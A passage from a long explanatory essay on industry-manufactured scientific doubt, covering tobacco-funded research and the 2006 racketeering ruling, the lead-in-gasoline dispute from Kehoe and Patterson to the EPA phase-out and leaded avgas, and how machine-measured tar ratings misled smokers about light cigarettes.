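The research committee, renamed the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964, gave grants to scientists at universities and hospitals for more than four decades. Much of the money went to basic research on cancer and other diseases, including heredity, viruses and the immune system, and comparatively little went to testing whether cigarettes cause disease. Company lawyers also helped choose a separate group of "special projects" that could be useful in court or before Congress.

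*Social Studies of Science and denialism* describes a cruder part of the strategy, in which companies hired well-known scientists and funded pseudo-studies designed to contradict the population studies. The European Environment Agency reports that tobacco companies used similar methods from the 1970s to dispute the risks of second-hand smoke, and notes that sponsoring and criticizing research is expensive. Public health groups could rarely afford to do the same.

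People inside the industry reached conclusions that the companies denied in public. In February 1953, eleven months before the Frank Statement, the R.J. Reynolds chemist Claude Teague reviewed the published research for his employer. He wrote that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. British tobacco scientists toured American companies and laboratories in 1958 and reported that nearly everyone they met believed smoking caused lung cancer.

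In 1963 Addison Yeaman, the top lawyer at the cigarette company Brown & Williamson, wrote that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. The Surgeon General did not call nicotine addictive until 25 years later. In a 1969 memo, Brown & Williamson described its strategy with the words "Doubt is our product."

A chemist's review does not prove what the chief executives believed in January 1954, but the later documents are harder to dismiss because they come from several companies and from senior staff. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* adds that a planning document written for a British tobacco company in 1989 shows the industry knew that voluntary limits on its marketing were ineffective. Companies promoted these limits anyway, partly to prevent legislation.

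### The court's findings

The US government sued the main cigarette companies in 1999 under racketeering laws, which Congress had written mainly to fight organized crime. The companies argued that their promises in the Frank Statement were not false when made, and that they had kept those promises over the following decades.

Judge Gladys Kessler rejected the tobacco companies' defense in August 2006, after a nine-month trial without a jury. Her opinion, *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2006), runs to about 1,700 pages. California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies* reports that she found "overwhelming evidence" that the companies had broken racketeering laws. They had deceived the public about the harms of smoking, "low tar" cigarettes, and how they designed cigarettes to deliver nicotine. The court's *Final Judgment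 and Remedial Order* held them liable on both racketeering counts.

The remedies were modest compared with the findings. Kessler ordered the companies to stop using terms such as "light" and to publish corrective statements, but appeals delayed the statements until 2017. The government had asked for a $10 billion program to help people quit smoking, but an appeals court had already ruled that remedies under this law could only prevent future violations. Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al* also lists, among the remedies, the disbanding of several industry trade and research associations. The Council for Tobacco Research had already closed under settlements reached in 1998.

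### Honest error and manufactured doubt

Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, calls Kehoe the lead industry's designated spokesman. That is a fair description of his role, but it does not show that he lied. Nriagu asserts that Kehoe knew his 1925 promise meant nothing, but cites no private admission by Kehoe that he doubted his own conclusions. In *The Polluters*, a review of a history of industrial pollution, Howard (2011) describes "often well-meaning" experts who simply thought they knew best how to manage the pollution. Kehoe may have been like them.

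Kehoe's sincerity did not make his error less harmful. By the early 1970s, American refiners were using more than 270,000 tons of lead a year. His interest in the outcome probably made it easier for him to accept a convenient assumption, and because the industry controlled funding, few people could test it. Independent researchers with their own laboratories could have corrected him. They would have helped less against the tobacco industry's campaign, because independent researchers had already published strong evidence. The cigarette companies needed only to persuade smokers and politicians that the question was still open.

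Defenders of company-funded research can point out that some of it was good. Kehoe's measurements correctly showed that lead was widespread and that the body excretes much of what it absorbs. Many of the tobacco industry's grants went to respected scientists who published sound work. Companies also know their products well, and it seems fair for them, rather than taxpayers, to pay for the testing.

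This defends the scientists well, but the companies less well. A sound study of cancer viruses cannot show whether cigarettes are safe, but a company can use it to claim that scientists are still looking for the cause of cancer. Similarly, good measurements of lead in ordinary people cannot show that the lead is natural. In both cases, the main problems were the questions the research left out and what the companies said it proved.

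The defense that early doubt was reasonable is stronger for some years than for others. In 1925 nobody had shown that exhaust from leaded gasoline harmed the public, and in early 1954 a careful scientist could still want to see the studies of healthy smokers. By 1964 seven such studies had found similar results. R. A. Fisher also doubted the link between smoking and cancer, but he proposed a specific alternative that others could test. The companies demanded "proof" without proposing anything testable, so no result could satisfy them.

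### Telling an honest call for research from a delaying one

The clearest sign of bad faith is a gap between what a company says in public and what its staff write in private. This sign was of little use at the time, because researchers did not publish the first studies of the tobacco industry's internal documents until 1995. Regulators in 1925 or 1954 would have needed signs visible from outside the companies.

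One question was whether the companies said what result would change their minds, and by when. The National Academy of Sciences did roughly this for CFCs in 1976, when it advised waiting no more than two years. Kehoe promised to act on proof of "an actual hazard" but did not say what would count as proof or who would decide. An industry spokesman complained in 1975 that critics who wanted companies to prove lead safe had not defined proof either. He was right that nobody can prove a substance absolutely safe, but that did not justify continuing to sell lead without an agreed standard of proof.

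It also mattered whether the research addressed the disputed question. CFC producers had an obvious interest in delay, but the reaction rates that scientists were measuring in the 1970s could change the forecast of ozone loss. Research on the inheritance of cancer, by contrast, could reveal little about the risks of cigarettes. Regulators could also have asked whether researchers were free to publish. Those on the Bureau of Mines study lacked that freedom even before they had any results.

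People at the time could also have looked at who bore the risk during the wait. The cigarette companies kept selling and advertising while they called for more research, so the delay did great harm to their customers but none to them. Ethyl's suspension of sales in 1925 was much better because it gave the company a reason to want a quick answer. But the suspension ended after about a year, even though the committee had just warned that its study was too short to settle the question.

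## Exposure measurements and the removal of lead from gasoline

Clair Patterson, whose 1965 paper challenged Kehoe's view of natural lead, worked at the California Institute of Technology. He had discovered lead contamination by accident while working out the age of the Earth.

### How Patterson estimated natural lead

Uranium decays into lead at a known rate, so geochemists can date a rock from its mix of lead isotopes, forms of the element with different atomic weights. The amounts of lead are tiny, and Patterson kept finding far more than theory predicted in his chemicals, soil and ice. He built a laboratory with filtered air, where staff wore gowns and masks and used water and chemicals they had purified to remove lead.

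Other laboratories, including Kehoe's, had lead in their air, instruments and chemicals, which contaminated samples and hid the difference between natural and modern levels. If contamination adds 50 units of lead to every sample, a modern sample containing 100 units reads 150 and an ancient one containing 1 unit reads 51, so a hundredfold difference looks threefold.

By 1965 Patterson and his colleagues had several kinds of evidence that industry had spread lead around the world. Industry was producing about 100 times as much lead as rivers naturally carried to the oceans. The lead in Greenland's snow had increased substantially over the previous few decades. The lead in Los Angeles air, San Diego gasoline and snow on a remote slope of Mount Lassen all had the same mix of isotopes, which differed from that of lead deposited on the seabed off California in prehistoric times.

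Caltech's *Lead*, a summary of Patterson's work from October 1965, compares the lead people absorbed each day with what they would have absorbed in an uncontaminated world.

| Source | Natural (micrograms a day) | Typical in 1965 (micrograms a day) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1 | 20 |
| Water | 0.05 | 1 |
| Air | 0.004 | 10 in cities, 1 in the country |
| Tobacco (one and a half packs a day) | None | 10 |

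A non-smoker in a city absorbed about 31 micrograms of lead a day, roughly 30 times the natural amount. Patterson estimated that the average person's body contained about 100 times as much lead as it naturally would. The average American's blood contained 0.25 parts per million of lead, and doctors recognized poisoning at 0.5 to 0.8 parts per million.

Patterson had inferred the natural figures by comparing lead with similar metals, such as barium and calcium, and working out how much lead ought to be in the environment and the body. The estimates were rough. If the body excretes a fixed fraction of its lead, as Kehoe's experiments suggested, absorbing 30 times the natural amount should leave 30 times as much in the body, not 100. Patterson later measured lead directly in mummies older than the Iron Age, tuna from deep in the Pacific and dated layers of Greenland ice. According to Needleman,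 this work showed that technology had increased the lead in people's bodies a hundredfold.

Patterson also objected to the word "normal," which scientists used for both average and harmless levels of lead. He called the levels found in most people "typical" and used "natural" only for levels from before people contaminated the environment. This distinction removed Kehoe's main reason for thinking ordinary exposure was safe.

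### What the work cost him

Kehoe reviewed Patterson's 1965 paper for the journal that published it. He recommended publication so that readers could see the paper's faults, and called its conclusions about natural lead "remarkably naive." He thought the body had shown it could adapt to the extra lead. Patterson replied that a few thousand years was far too short for people to have evolved a tolerance.

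Representatives of the Ethyl Corporation then visited Patterson and, as he recalled, tried to "buy me out" with research money. He responded with a lecture predicting that science would eventually shut down their operations. Afterwards the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute did not renew his research contracts, and some Caltech trustees asked his department chairman to dismiss him. Needleman's account of the pressure cites a letter Patterson wrote to him in 1992. The timing is suspicious, but it does not prove that Ethyl caused Patterson to lose the contracts.

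In 1966 Patterson and Kehoe testified a week apart to Edmund Muskie's Senate subcommittee. Kehoe said the air in Cincinnati contained no more lead than it had decades earlier, despite the growth in traffic. Patterson pointed out that a separate air-sampling network had found an increase in the same city. Kehoe's group had taken more of its early samples at industrial sites, which could have produced a false decline. Patterson also argued that harm from lead increases gradually with the dose, so diagnosed poisoning was only the extreme end of a range.

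Muskie then led the passage of the Clean Air Act of 1970, which gave the government power over fuel additives. Soon afterwards, the National Research Council left Patterson off its panel on airborne lead. The Academy appointed him to a second panel, which reported in 1980. According to Needleman, Patterson disagreed with his colleagues on that panel strongly enough to write a dissenting chapter.

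### Lead in children's teeth

Patterson had shown that almost everyone carried abnormal amounts of lead, and the next step was to find out whether those amounts were harmful. Blood tests were poorly suited to this because lead moves from the blood into the bones. A child who swallowed lead at two might have little in the blood at six, when a psychologist could measure the effects.

Herbert Needleman, a pediatrician and psychiatrist, realized that he could measure children's exposure to lead from their baby teeth, which store it. In the early 1970s he bought baby teeth in Philadelphia with a $500 federal grant, according to Pitt Med (2001), his medical school's magazine. Inner-city children had more lead in their teeth than suburban children, although none of them showed signs of poisoning.

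At Harvard, Needleman used the same method to study children in Massachusetts. He and his colleagues published the results in *Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children with elevated dentine lead* (1979). They compared 58 children with high lead levels in their dentine, the hard tissue under a tooth's enamel, with 100 who had low levels. High meant 27 parts per million or more, according to the public health blog The Pump Handle, and low meant under 5.1. The high-lead children scored significantly lower on an IQ test, on measures of attention and on tests of how well they processed speech and sound. The IQ gap was five or six points, according to Pitt Med.

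Across a population, such a gap would roughly double the number of people with serious intellectual difficulties. IQ tests are scaled so that the average score is 100 and about 2.3 percent of people score below 70. If everyone lost five points, about 4.8 percent would score below 70.

Poverty could have confounded the comparison, because poor children were more likely to live near heavy traffic or in homes with peeling lead paint, and may have done worse on the tests for other reasons. Needleman's team examined 39 other variables, including the parents' IQ, and concluded that none explained the differences. The researchers also asked teachers about the classroom behavior of all 2,146 children whose teeth they had analyzed. Problems were more common among children with more lead in their teeth. This added evidence about children with intermediate lead levels, whom the IQ comparison had left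 out.

The study could not rule out that children with learning difficulties swallowed more dust and paint. Needleman later measured lead in blood from umbilical cords, before the babies could have swallowed either, and found that those with more lead developed more slowly. *Neuropsychological dysfunction in children with chronic low-level lead absorption* (1975), a study by other researchers, had tested symptom-free children living near a lead smelter. Children averaging 48 micrograms of lead per 100 milliliters of blood scored lower on the non-verbal part of an IQ test than similar children averaging 27.

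### The case against Needleman

Six months after the 1979 paper, a lead and zinc trade organization asked Needleman for his data, and he declined. The psychologist Claire Ernhart criticized the study in a medical journal in 1981 and in testimony to the EPA the next year. The agency reviewed her objections and accepted his findings, according to a profile by Liza Gross printed with Needleman's *The Case of Deborah Rice* (2008).

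In 1991 Ernhart and another psychologist accused Needleman of scientific misconduct. Both had been expert witnesses for the lead industry, and the lawyer who filed the complaint worked for a firm with links to Ethyl. The University of Pittsburgh planned to hear the case in private, but Needleman wanted open hearings and sued. The faculty assembly voted for open hearings and 400 scientists supported him, after which he got them. The committee unanimously found that he had not committed misconduct.

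The committee told Needleman to correct and clarify his descriptions of some of his methods, and to make his full data available to other researchers. His critics therefore had a reasonable complaint about openness, but the committee considered his conclusions robust, and researchers in Australia and elsewhere found similar effects. The accusation still harmed Needleman, who recalls in Goodman's *Scientists Exonerated By ORI Report Lingering Wounds* having "no original ideas" while the case was pending.

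### Regulating before the evidence was complete

American regulators acted before Needleman published his results. By then, gas stations had been selling unleaded gasoline for about five years. New cars needed it because lead ruins catalytic converters. Unleaded gasoline could contain at most 0.05 grams of lead per gallon, compared with up to 4 grams in leaded gasoline.

The EPA's health-based limits on leaded gasoline were harder to justify. In *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, Bridbord and Hanson (2009) describe drafting them as young employees in their first years at the agency. Although they are describing their own work, they are frank about the weaknesses in their evidence.

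The EPA's first proposal, in February 1972, was based on three claims. Above about 40 micrograms per deciliter of blood, lead interferes with the production of heme, the part of hemoglobin that carries oxygen. Air with more than 2 micrograms of lead per cubic meter helped to push people over that level. Most of the lead in city air came from cars. The claim connecting lead in air to lead in blood was the weakest, because the studies behind it did not account for lead that people took in from paint, dust and other sources. Few scientists would publicly support the proposal, and some feared that it would distract from lead paint.

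The EPA proposed the limits again in January 1973 with a different argument. Dirt and dust contained more lead near busy roads, and young children swallow both. The agency now aimed to cut the total amount of lead coming out of cars by 60 to 65 percent between 1971 and 1980, rather than to reach a particular level of lead in the air.

Industry witnesses warned that the proposed limits on lead in gasoline could close as many as 50 refineries, and others said the limits would worsen the gasoline shortage that followed the Arab oil embargo. Some senior executives told Bridbord and Hanson that removing lead was politically impossible. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, went to court, and in October 1973 the judges gave the EPA 30 days to decide. The agency then issued the limits. Bridbord and Hanson write that only one small, old refinery closed, purportedly because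 of the rules on lead.

Ethyl and other companies sued, and in 1976 a federal appeals court upheld the limits. It ruled that the Clean Air Act allowed the EPA to act against a significant risk of harm without proving that the harm had occurred. The 1973 rule would probably have failed under the standard Kehoe proposed in 1925. According to *Ethyl lead gas history*, none of the lawyers in the litigation knew that scientists had argued about leaded gasoline half a century earlier.

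### The blood survey

The missing evidence linking leaded gasoline to lead in people's blood came from a survey that was not designed to look for it. Between 1976 and 1980, government health workers examined a representative sample of Americans for the Second National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey. CDC's *Blood-Lead Levels in U.S. Population* explains that one part of the survey measured exposure to toxic substances and the main test for lead was a blood sample. Nearly 10,000 people gave blood for this test.

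The amount of lead used in gasoline happened to halve during the survey, as health limits tightened and new cars switched to unleaded. Joseph Annest and his colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in June 1983 that average blood lead had fallen by 5.4 micrograms per deciliter, or 37 percent, over the same four years, which implies a fall from about 14.6 to 9.2.

A simple model shows how much of the lead in people's blood this attributes to gasoline. Suppose that blood lead B consists of a fixed amount a from other sources and an amount proportional to the lead in gasoline, G:

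B = a + bG

If gasoline's contribution to blood lead was proportional to the amount of lead used in gasoline, and halving that amount lowered blood lead by 37 percent, then gasoline accounted for about 74 percent of blood lead at the start. This estimate is probably too high, because lead from other sources, such as the solder in food cans, may have been falling too. But the lead industry had told the EPA that airborne lead made a negligible contribution, which could be true only if other sources accounted for nearly the whole decline.

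Earlier studies had mostly compared different people at the same time, such as children living near highways and children living further away. The children near highways had more lead in their blood, but they might also have lived in older homes with more lead paint. The national survey provided a natural experiment, in which researchers observe what happens when something outside their control changes the suspected cause. Old paint does not disappear from a country's homes in four years, so it could not easily explain a drop of more than a third in blood lead.

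Annest's team found no sign that laboratory errors or the survey's design had caused the decline. Lead levels could have appeared to fall if laboratories had become better at keeping stray lead out of their samples, as Patterson had, or if the survey teams had visited more contaminated places first as they moved around the country. The decline remained after the team adjusted for age, race, sex, income, region, season and how urban an area was.

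In addition to the survey evidence, EPA analysts compared gasoline lead with blood lead in a CDC screening program for children and in records from Chicago, New York and Louisville. In Chicago they looked separately at children with and without lead paint hazards at home. Their report, *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985), works through many of the considerations that Hill set out in 1965.

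### From relaxing the limits to the 1985 cut

The survey's first results came out in 1982, when the Reagan administration was considering whether to relax the limits. The Environmental Defense Fund (2011), which campaigned against leaded gasoline, says companies that profited from lead tried to reverse the reductions three times, in 1978, 1982 and 1985. The EPA tightened the rules instead of relaxing them. The old limit had applied to the average of all the gasoline a refinery made, so as unleaded sales grew, refiners could put more lead in each leaded gallon. The new limit applied to leaded gasoline alone, which could contain an average of no more than 1.10 grams of lead per gallon.

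In March 1985 the EPA ordered a 91 percent cut in this limit, to 0.10 grams per gallon from January 1986, with an interim limit of 0.50 grams from July 1985. Refiners who reduced lead early could save their unused allowance for later. The agency did not ban lead entirely because some older engines needed it to protect their valve seats, the surfaces the valves close against. According to *Air Pollution* (1986), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, the agency had concluded that these engines needed between 0.04 and 0.07 grams per gallon.

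The economic analysis behind the 1985 rule compared the extra cost of refining with several benefits. Fewer children would need medical treatment or special education, cars would need less maintenance and use slightly less fuel, and working catalytic converters would reduce other pollutants. According to the Cry Wolf Project (1985), an archive on past disputes over regulation, the analysis found that benefits exceeded costs by $700 million in 1985 alone, mostly from lower medical and car maintenance bills. In a review of 15 of its own economic analyses, which together cost about $10 million, EPA (2018) credits the recommendation to eliminate lead from fuel with adding $6.7 billion in net benefits, the largest gain of any.

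The analysts also estimated the benefits of fewer heart attacks and strokes, using new research that linked lead to high blood pressure in men. The EPA did not rely on this research for the 1985 rule because other scientists had not had time to review it.

The calculation changed the argument by estimating the cost of delay. In the 1970s the companies could point to definite costs for refiners and uncertain benefits for children. By 1985 the EPA could use the blood survey to estimate how many children would fall below a given blood lead level for each gram of lead removed, and could use research like Needleman's to estimate roughly what that was worth.

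### Health evidence or catalytic converters?

Catalytic converters forced refiners to learn how to make high-octane fuel without lead and gas stations to install pumps for it. This probably made the later health rules much cheaper to meet. In 1985 the EPA was confident that refiners could meet the new limit with the equipment they already had.

Even after new cars had catalytic converters, older cars still used leaded gasoline, and some people put it in newer cars too. A 1983 EPA survey found that about 15.5 percent of vehicles that needed unleaded gasoline were running on leaded.

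The speed of the 1985 cut is also hard to explain by converters alone. If refiners had kept putting 1.10 grams of lead in each leaded gallon, and leaded sales had fallen 15 percent a year as old cars were scrapped, a 91 percent reduction would have taken almost 15 years. The rule required it in less than one year. The 15 percent rate is an assumption, but even at 30 percent a year the reduction would have taken nearly seven years.

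Protecting catalytic converters was one of the EPA's two legal grounds for the 1985 rule, so even this cut did not depend entirely on the health evidence. But the agency described protecting health and the environment as its main objective. Between 1976 and 1980 the converter and health rules were both in effect, and the blood survey cannot show how much each contributed to the decline in blood lead.

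Most plausibly, catalytic converters started the removal of lead and made it affordable, while the health evidence made it faster and more complete. Patterson helped make lead an issue for Congress and regulators before the rules existed. Needleman's study came after the main rules but strengthened the case for keeping and tightening them.

Americans' exposure to lead fell sharply. In 1970 the country burned 89 billion gallons of gasoline containing about 2.2 grams of lead each, according to *Lead in archived hair documents a decline in lead exposure to humans*, a 2026 study of hair samples from Utah. That is almost a kilogram of lead for every American. The average blood lead of American children fell from 15 micrograms per deciliter in 1978 to 3.6 by the late 1990s. The removal of lead from gasoline was not the only reason exposure fell. Two large smelters near Salt Lake City had also closed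 by the early 1970s, which complicates the hair study's results.

### The end of leaded road fuel, and the planes that still use it

Many countries did not require catalytic converters, so they had less reason to switch to unleaded gasoline unless they were worried about health. Bridbord and Hanson think the American health rule encouraged other governments to act. But 117 countries still used leaded gasoline in 2002, when UNEP began hosting a partnership of governments, companies and other groups to eliminate it. According to UNEP, the partnership supported 86 of those countries. The harm from lead was already established by then, and the partnership mainly helped governments and refineries change over.

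Sub-Saharan Africa stopped using leaded gasoline in 2006. Algeria, the last country to stop, announced its decision in June 2021 and planned to sell leaded fuel until the end of the year, but stocks ran out in July, according to Fuels & Lubes' *UNEP partnership announces end of lead use in gasoline*. UNEP estimates that the worldwide phase-out saves $2.4 trillion a year (Kannampilly 2021, *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings*).

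Small piston-engined planes still burn leaded fuel. Their most common gasoline can contain about 2 grams of lead per gallon, close to what American cars used in 1970. Many of the engines need high-octane fuel, and engine failure is far more dangerous in the air than on the road. Regulators therefore approve substitutes for specific engines and airframes. In July 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) added more than 1,200 engine models and 1,600 airframes to the approval for one unleaded fuel, according to *FAA Expands Approval List For Swift Fuels' 100R Unleaded Avgas* (Walsh, 2026).

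Later that month the FAA published its final transition plan, which keeps the goal of ending leaded aviation gasoline by 2030 but leaves the detailed schedules unsettled (Ryan, *Final Unleaded Avgas Transition Plan Is Here*, 2026). Alaska's target is 2032, and federal investigators are asking pilots there about fuel supplies and operating costs (Ryan, *GAO Seeks Alaska Pilots' Input on Unleaded Avgas*, 2026).

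Offering an unleaded substitute has not been enough to end sales of leaded aviation fuel. One San Diego airport sold more than a million gallons of leaded fuel over two years while also offering an unleaded one, according to *San Diego Airport Tops U.S. in Leaded Avgas Sales* (Walsh, 2026).

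## Machine tests of cigarette tar and nicotine

The official American test for cigarettes measured smoke in a machine, unlike the American blood survey, which measured lead in people. The test is the clearest case in these histories of false comfort, which means believing that a hazard is small or under control because of a measurement that does not show this. For about four decades, its results encouraged smokers to think that changing brands would protect them.

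### How the machine smokes

In March 1966 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising in the United States, told cigarette companies that they could advertise tar and nicotine figures if the figures came from a standard test, the Cambridge Filter method, and the companies added no health claims. The commission's laboratory was ready by mid-1967, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Smoking and Tobacco Control Monograph No. 7*.

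The machine takes a two-second puff of 35 milliliters once a minute until the cigarette has burned down to a set length. A filter pad catches the particles in the smoke. Technicians weigh the pad, subtract the water and nicotine, and call the rest tar. Tar is therefore the combined weight of many chemicals, and the figure does not distinguish the more dangerous ones from the less dangerous ones.

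Tobacco industry researchers had chosen the puff settings arbitrarily in the 1930s, when nearly all cigarettes were unfiltered and about the same size, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields of Tar* (2001).

Most public health officials in 1966 thought that cigarettes with less tar would cause less lung cancer. This was a reasonable guess, since heavy smokers had more lung cancer than light smokers and tar caused tumors in mice. Many smokers could not or would not quit, so a less harmful cigarette seemed worth having.

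According to its notice in the Federal Register (2008), the FTC recognized that no known test could reproduce how people smoke, so it settled for uniform figures that would let smokers compare brands. An unrealistic test can still rank products correctly if people use all of them in much the same way, but people smoked different cigarettes differently.

### How the rating came apart from the dose

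The average tar rating of American cigarettes, weighted by sales, fell 44 percent, from 21.6 milligrams in 1968 to 12.0 in 1997. Manufacturers achieved part of this drop by reducing the number of puffs the machine took from each cigarette. They could use faster-burning paper, or they could lengthen the wrapper around the filter, which made the machine stop sooner and left tobacco that a person could still smoke. In 12 best-selling Canadian brands, the number of puffs the machine took fell from 9.8 to 8.8 between 1969 and 1974, which probably explains much of the 14 percent fall in their tar ratings.

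Ventilation holes in the filter mattered more. These rings of tiny perforations let in air that dilutes the smoke, and they are usually 11 to 15 millimeters from the mouth end, where the machine leaves them open. In a survey of 32 American brands, air from the holes made up 0 to 83 percent of each machine puff, depending on the brand.

The tobacco in low-rated cigarettes contained about as much nicotine as the tobacco in average ones. Brands rated at 0.1 milligrams of nicotine contained 8.7 to 11.2 milligrams, while the average American cigarette contained 10.2.

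Most smokers are addicted to nicotine and adjust how they smoke to keep getting it, which researchers call compensation. Across 32 studies, people puffed an average of 43 milliliters and waited 34 seconds between puffs, drawing in about twice as much smoke a minute as the machine. The comparison between brands could still have been accurate if people had smoked every brand equally hard, but in one experiment smokers took puffs of 48 milliliters on low-nicotine cigarettes and about 36 on stronger ones.

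If a fraction d of each puff is air, a smoker who used to take undiluted puffs of volume V can get the same amount of smoke from a puff of volume V / (1 − d). The table applies this formula to four brands, with V set to the machine's puff volume of 35 milliliters.

| Brand | Tar rating (mg) | Air in each machine puff | Puff needed to match 35 ml of undiluted smoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marlboro | 16 | 13 percent | 40 ml |
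| Marlboro Lights | 10 | 23 percent | 45 ml |
| Virginia Slims Lights 100 | 8 | 40 percent | 58 ml |
| Carlton 100 | 1 | 83 percent | 206 ml |

Smokers can draw an extra 10 milliliters per puff from a Marlboro Light with little effort. The ventilation holes make larger puffs easier because the diluted smoke is less harsh and the cigarette offers less resistance. On one heavily ventilated brand, smokers needed half as much suction with the holes open as with them blocked.

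Smokers can also take more puffs. Suppose the machine takes ten puffs from an unventilated regular cigarette, drawing 350 milliliters of smoke that contains 16 milligrams of tar. A light version has the same tobacco, but half of each puff is air, so ten machine puffs contain 175 milliliters of smoke and the rating is 8 milligrams.

A smoker who takes ten 45-milliliter puffs from the regular cigarette draws in 450 milliliters of smoke, containing about 20.6 milligrams of tar. If the same person switches to the light version and takes 14 puffs of 60 milliliters, the total is 840 milliliters, but half of that is smoke, which contains 19.2 milligrams of tar. The smoker's tar dose falls by only 7 percent, although the light cigarette's rating is half that of the regular one.

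Taking larger puffs would not work for Carlton 100, because hardly anyone could take the 206-milliliter puff required. Smokers of such brands can cover the filter's ventilation holes with their lips or fingers, often without knowing the holes are there. In a machine test of a cigarette rated at 4.4 milligrams of tar, taping over half the holes raised the tar yield to 7.0 milligrams, and taping over all of them raised it to 12.6.

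Covering the holes explains less of the compensation than popular accounts suggest. When volunteers covered the holes on Carlton cigarettes with their lips, their exposure to carbon monoxide more than tripled, but doing the same with Marlboro Lights made no difference. The industry scientists Baker and Lewis argued in 1997 that hole-covering was too rare to matter much. They were roughly right about the popular brands, but their averages obscured its effect on the weakest ones. In a Swiss study by British American Tobacco, smokers put 43 percent of 1-milligram cigarettes far enough into their mouths to cover the holes, compared with 22 percent of full-strength ones.

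Smokers who compensated for lower nicotine also took in more tar, because the two come in the same smoke. In 1983, Neal Benowitz and his colleagues reported that smokers of low-yield cigarettes did not consume less nicotine. The National Cancer Institute later found little or no relationship between a brand's nicotine rating and the level of cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine, in smokers' blood.

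### What the companies knew

Cigarette companies had much of this evidence earlier. Philip Morris scientists recognized by 1961 that smokers would try to keep up their nicotine intake. In 1975 the company found that Marlboro smokers took in no less smoke when they smoked Marlboro Lights.

Some employees worried about misleading people. In a 1977 document, British American Tobacco staff asked whether the company should "'cheat' smokers by 'cheating' League Tables," the published rankings of brands by tar. In a 1984 document, company staff proposed designs that would let smokers get much more than the rated amount, "irrespective of the ethics involved."

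The best defense of the companies' silence is in a 1974 Philip Morris memo on whether the company had a moral duty to tell the FTC that some smokers got more tar than the rating. Its writer thought it had no such duty, because health officials already advised people to take fewer puffs and so must know that intake varied. Officials did know that, but random variation between smokers would have left the ranking of brands intact, whereas compensation made low-rated brands look better than they were. According to a statement by one FTC commissioner, Jon Leibowitz, the companies never gave the commission their research showing this.

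Brown & Williamson sold a brand called Barclay, whose filter carried air through plastic channels that a smoker's lips could easily crush or block. It was rated at 1 milligram of tar, but rival companies complained publicly to the FTC that smokers got far more. In 1985 the courts agreed that the test could not produce proper figures for that filter. The commission kept using the method for other brands.

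The ratings also affected which cigarettes the companies developed. Their scientists had worked on filters that removed particular poisons and on catalysts, such as palladium, that reduced cancer-causing chemicals in smoke. The companies never used this work to sell a cigarette that they had shown to be less toxic. To advertise one as safer, they would have had to admit that their other cigarettes were dangerous, whereas a low tar rating let them reassure smokers without that admission.

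### Did lower ratings reduce disease?

Filtered and low-tar cigarettes at first appeared to reduce the risk of lung cancer. Studies in the late 1960s and 1970s found less lung cancer among people who smoked them, and later studies in several populations found the same.

Comparing smokers of different brands is difficult because people chose their own. Those who picked low-tar cigarettes tended to worry about their health and may have been more likely to quit later, which would lower their risk whatever they smoked. Many studies also compared people who smoked the same number of cigarettes a day. Suppose someone switches from 20 regular cigarettes a day to 25 light ones and their risk stays the same. Such a study would compare this person with people who smoke 25 regular cigarettes, whose risk is higher, so the light brand would look safer.

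Two American Cancer Society studies, begun in 1959 and 1982, allow a comparison between periods rather than brands. Each followed more than a million people. The U.S. Surgeon General's *Consequences of Smoking* (2014) reports that smokers in the later study had a much higher death rate from lung cancer, even after researchers adjusted for how long and how much they had smoked. Tar ratings had fallen a great deal between the studies, which should have lowered the smokers' risk. The death rate from lung cancer among people who had never smoked hardly changed.

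National death rates also showed no benefit from low-tar cigarettes. A model based on smoking habits alone predicted that lung cancer death rates among white American men would fall by 12 percent between 1970 and 1985, but they rose by 26 percent. Such a model depends on uncertain assumptions about how cancer develops, but if low-tar cigarettes had been much safer, death rates should have been lower than it predicted.

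In a 2001 review, the National Cancer Institute concluded that the evidence did not indicate any public health benefit from 50 years of changes to cigarettes. Some smokers may still have benefited. The institute noted that lung cancer death rates among younger people in Britain had changed in ways that might point to different outcomes for people who had smoked only low-tar brands. But it argued that anyone who claimed a benefit should have to prove it, because a mistaken claim could keep people smoking. Many smokers had switched to light cigarettes when they might otherwise have quit.

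According to HHS, the US health department, changes in cigarette design and composition since the 1950s have increased the risk of adenocarcinoma, now the most common type of lung cancer. HHS says ventilated filters may have contributed. One hypothesis is that the ventilation holes change how people inhale, so that more smoke reaches the outer parts of the lungs, where this cancer usually grows.

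Peter Shields, a lung cancer specialist at Ohio State University, sees a "clear relationship" between the ventilation holes and the rise in adenocarcinoma, according to ecancer's *Light cigarettes no safer than any others*. But tobacco also changed over the same period. The U.S. Surgeon General describes one leading American brand in which NNK, a cancer-causing chemical, increased dramatically between 1978 and 1995. The tar rating could not have shown this increase, because it measures the total weight of the tar and not how much NNK the tar contains. The evidence that cigarettes became more likely to cause adenocarcinoma is stronger than the evidence that ventilation was the reason.

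### Withdrawing the test

The FTC abandoned the test in 2008, 14 years after it first sought help by asking the National Cancer Institute to hold a conference on the problem. In 1997 the commission proposed changes to the method. Cigarette companies wanted to keep the existing test, while public health agencies asked the commission to wait for a broader scientific review. The commission requested that review in 1998 and received the first part, a critical report from the institute, in 2001.

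In November 2008, 25 years after Benowitz's study and seven years after the institute's report, the FTC withdrew its 1966 guidance. The cigarette companies objected that smokers would have no way to compare brands and that each company might invent a test that favored its own brands. They suggested keeping the figures with a disclaimer, such as "results may vary." The commission replied that the figures were "confusing at best" and that nobody knew when scientists would agree on a replacement. It could have used the same reasoning years earlier, since it did not need a better measurement to withdraw a misleading one.

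The withdrawal ended the FTC's assurance that tar figures were generally acceptable, but it did not ban them. The FTC took no action on the word "light" because a court order against such terms was then under appeal. In June 2009, Congress passed a law that gave the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco. From June 2010, the law barred companies from describing cigarettes as "light," "low" or "mild" without the agency's permission. The European Union had banned such terms in 2003. Manufacturers kept the brands and distinguished them by color, so Marlboro Lights became Marlboro Gold.

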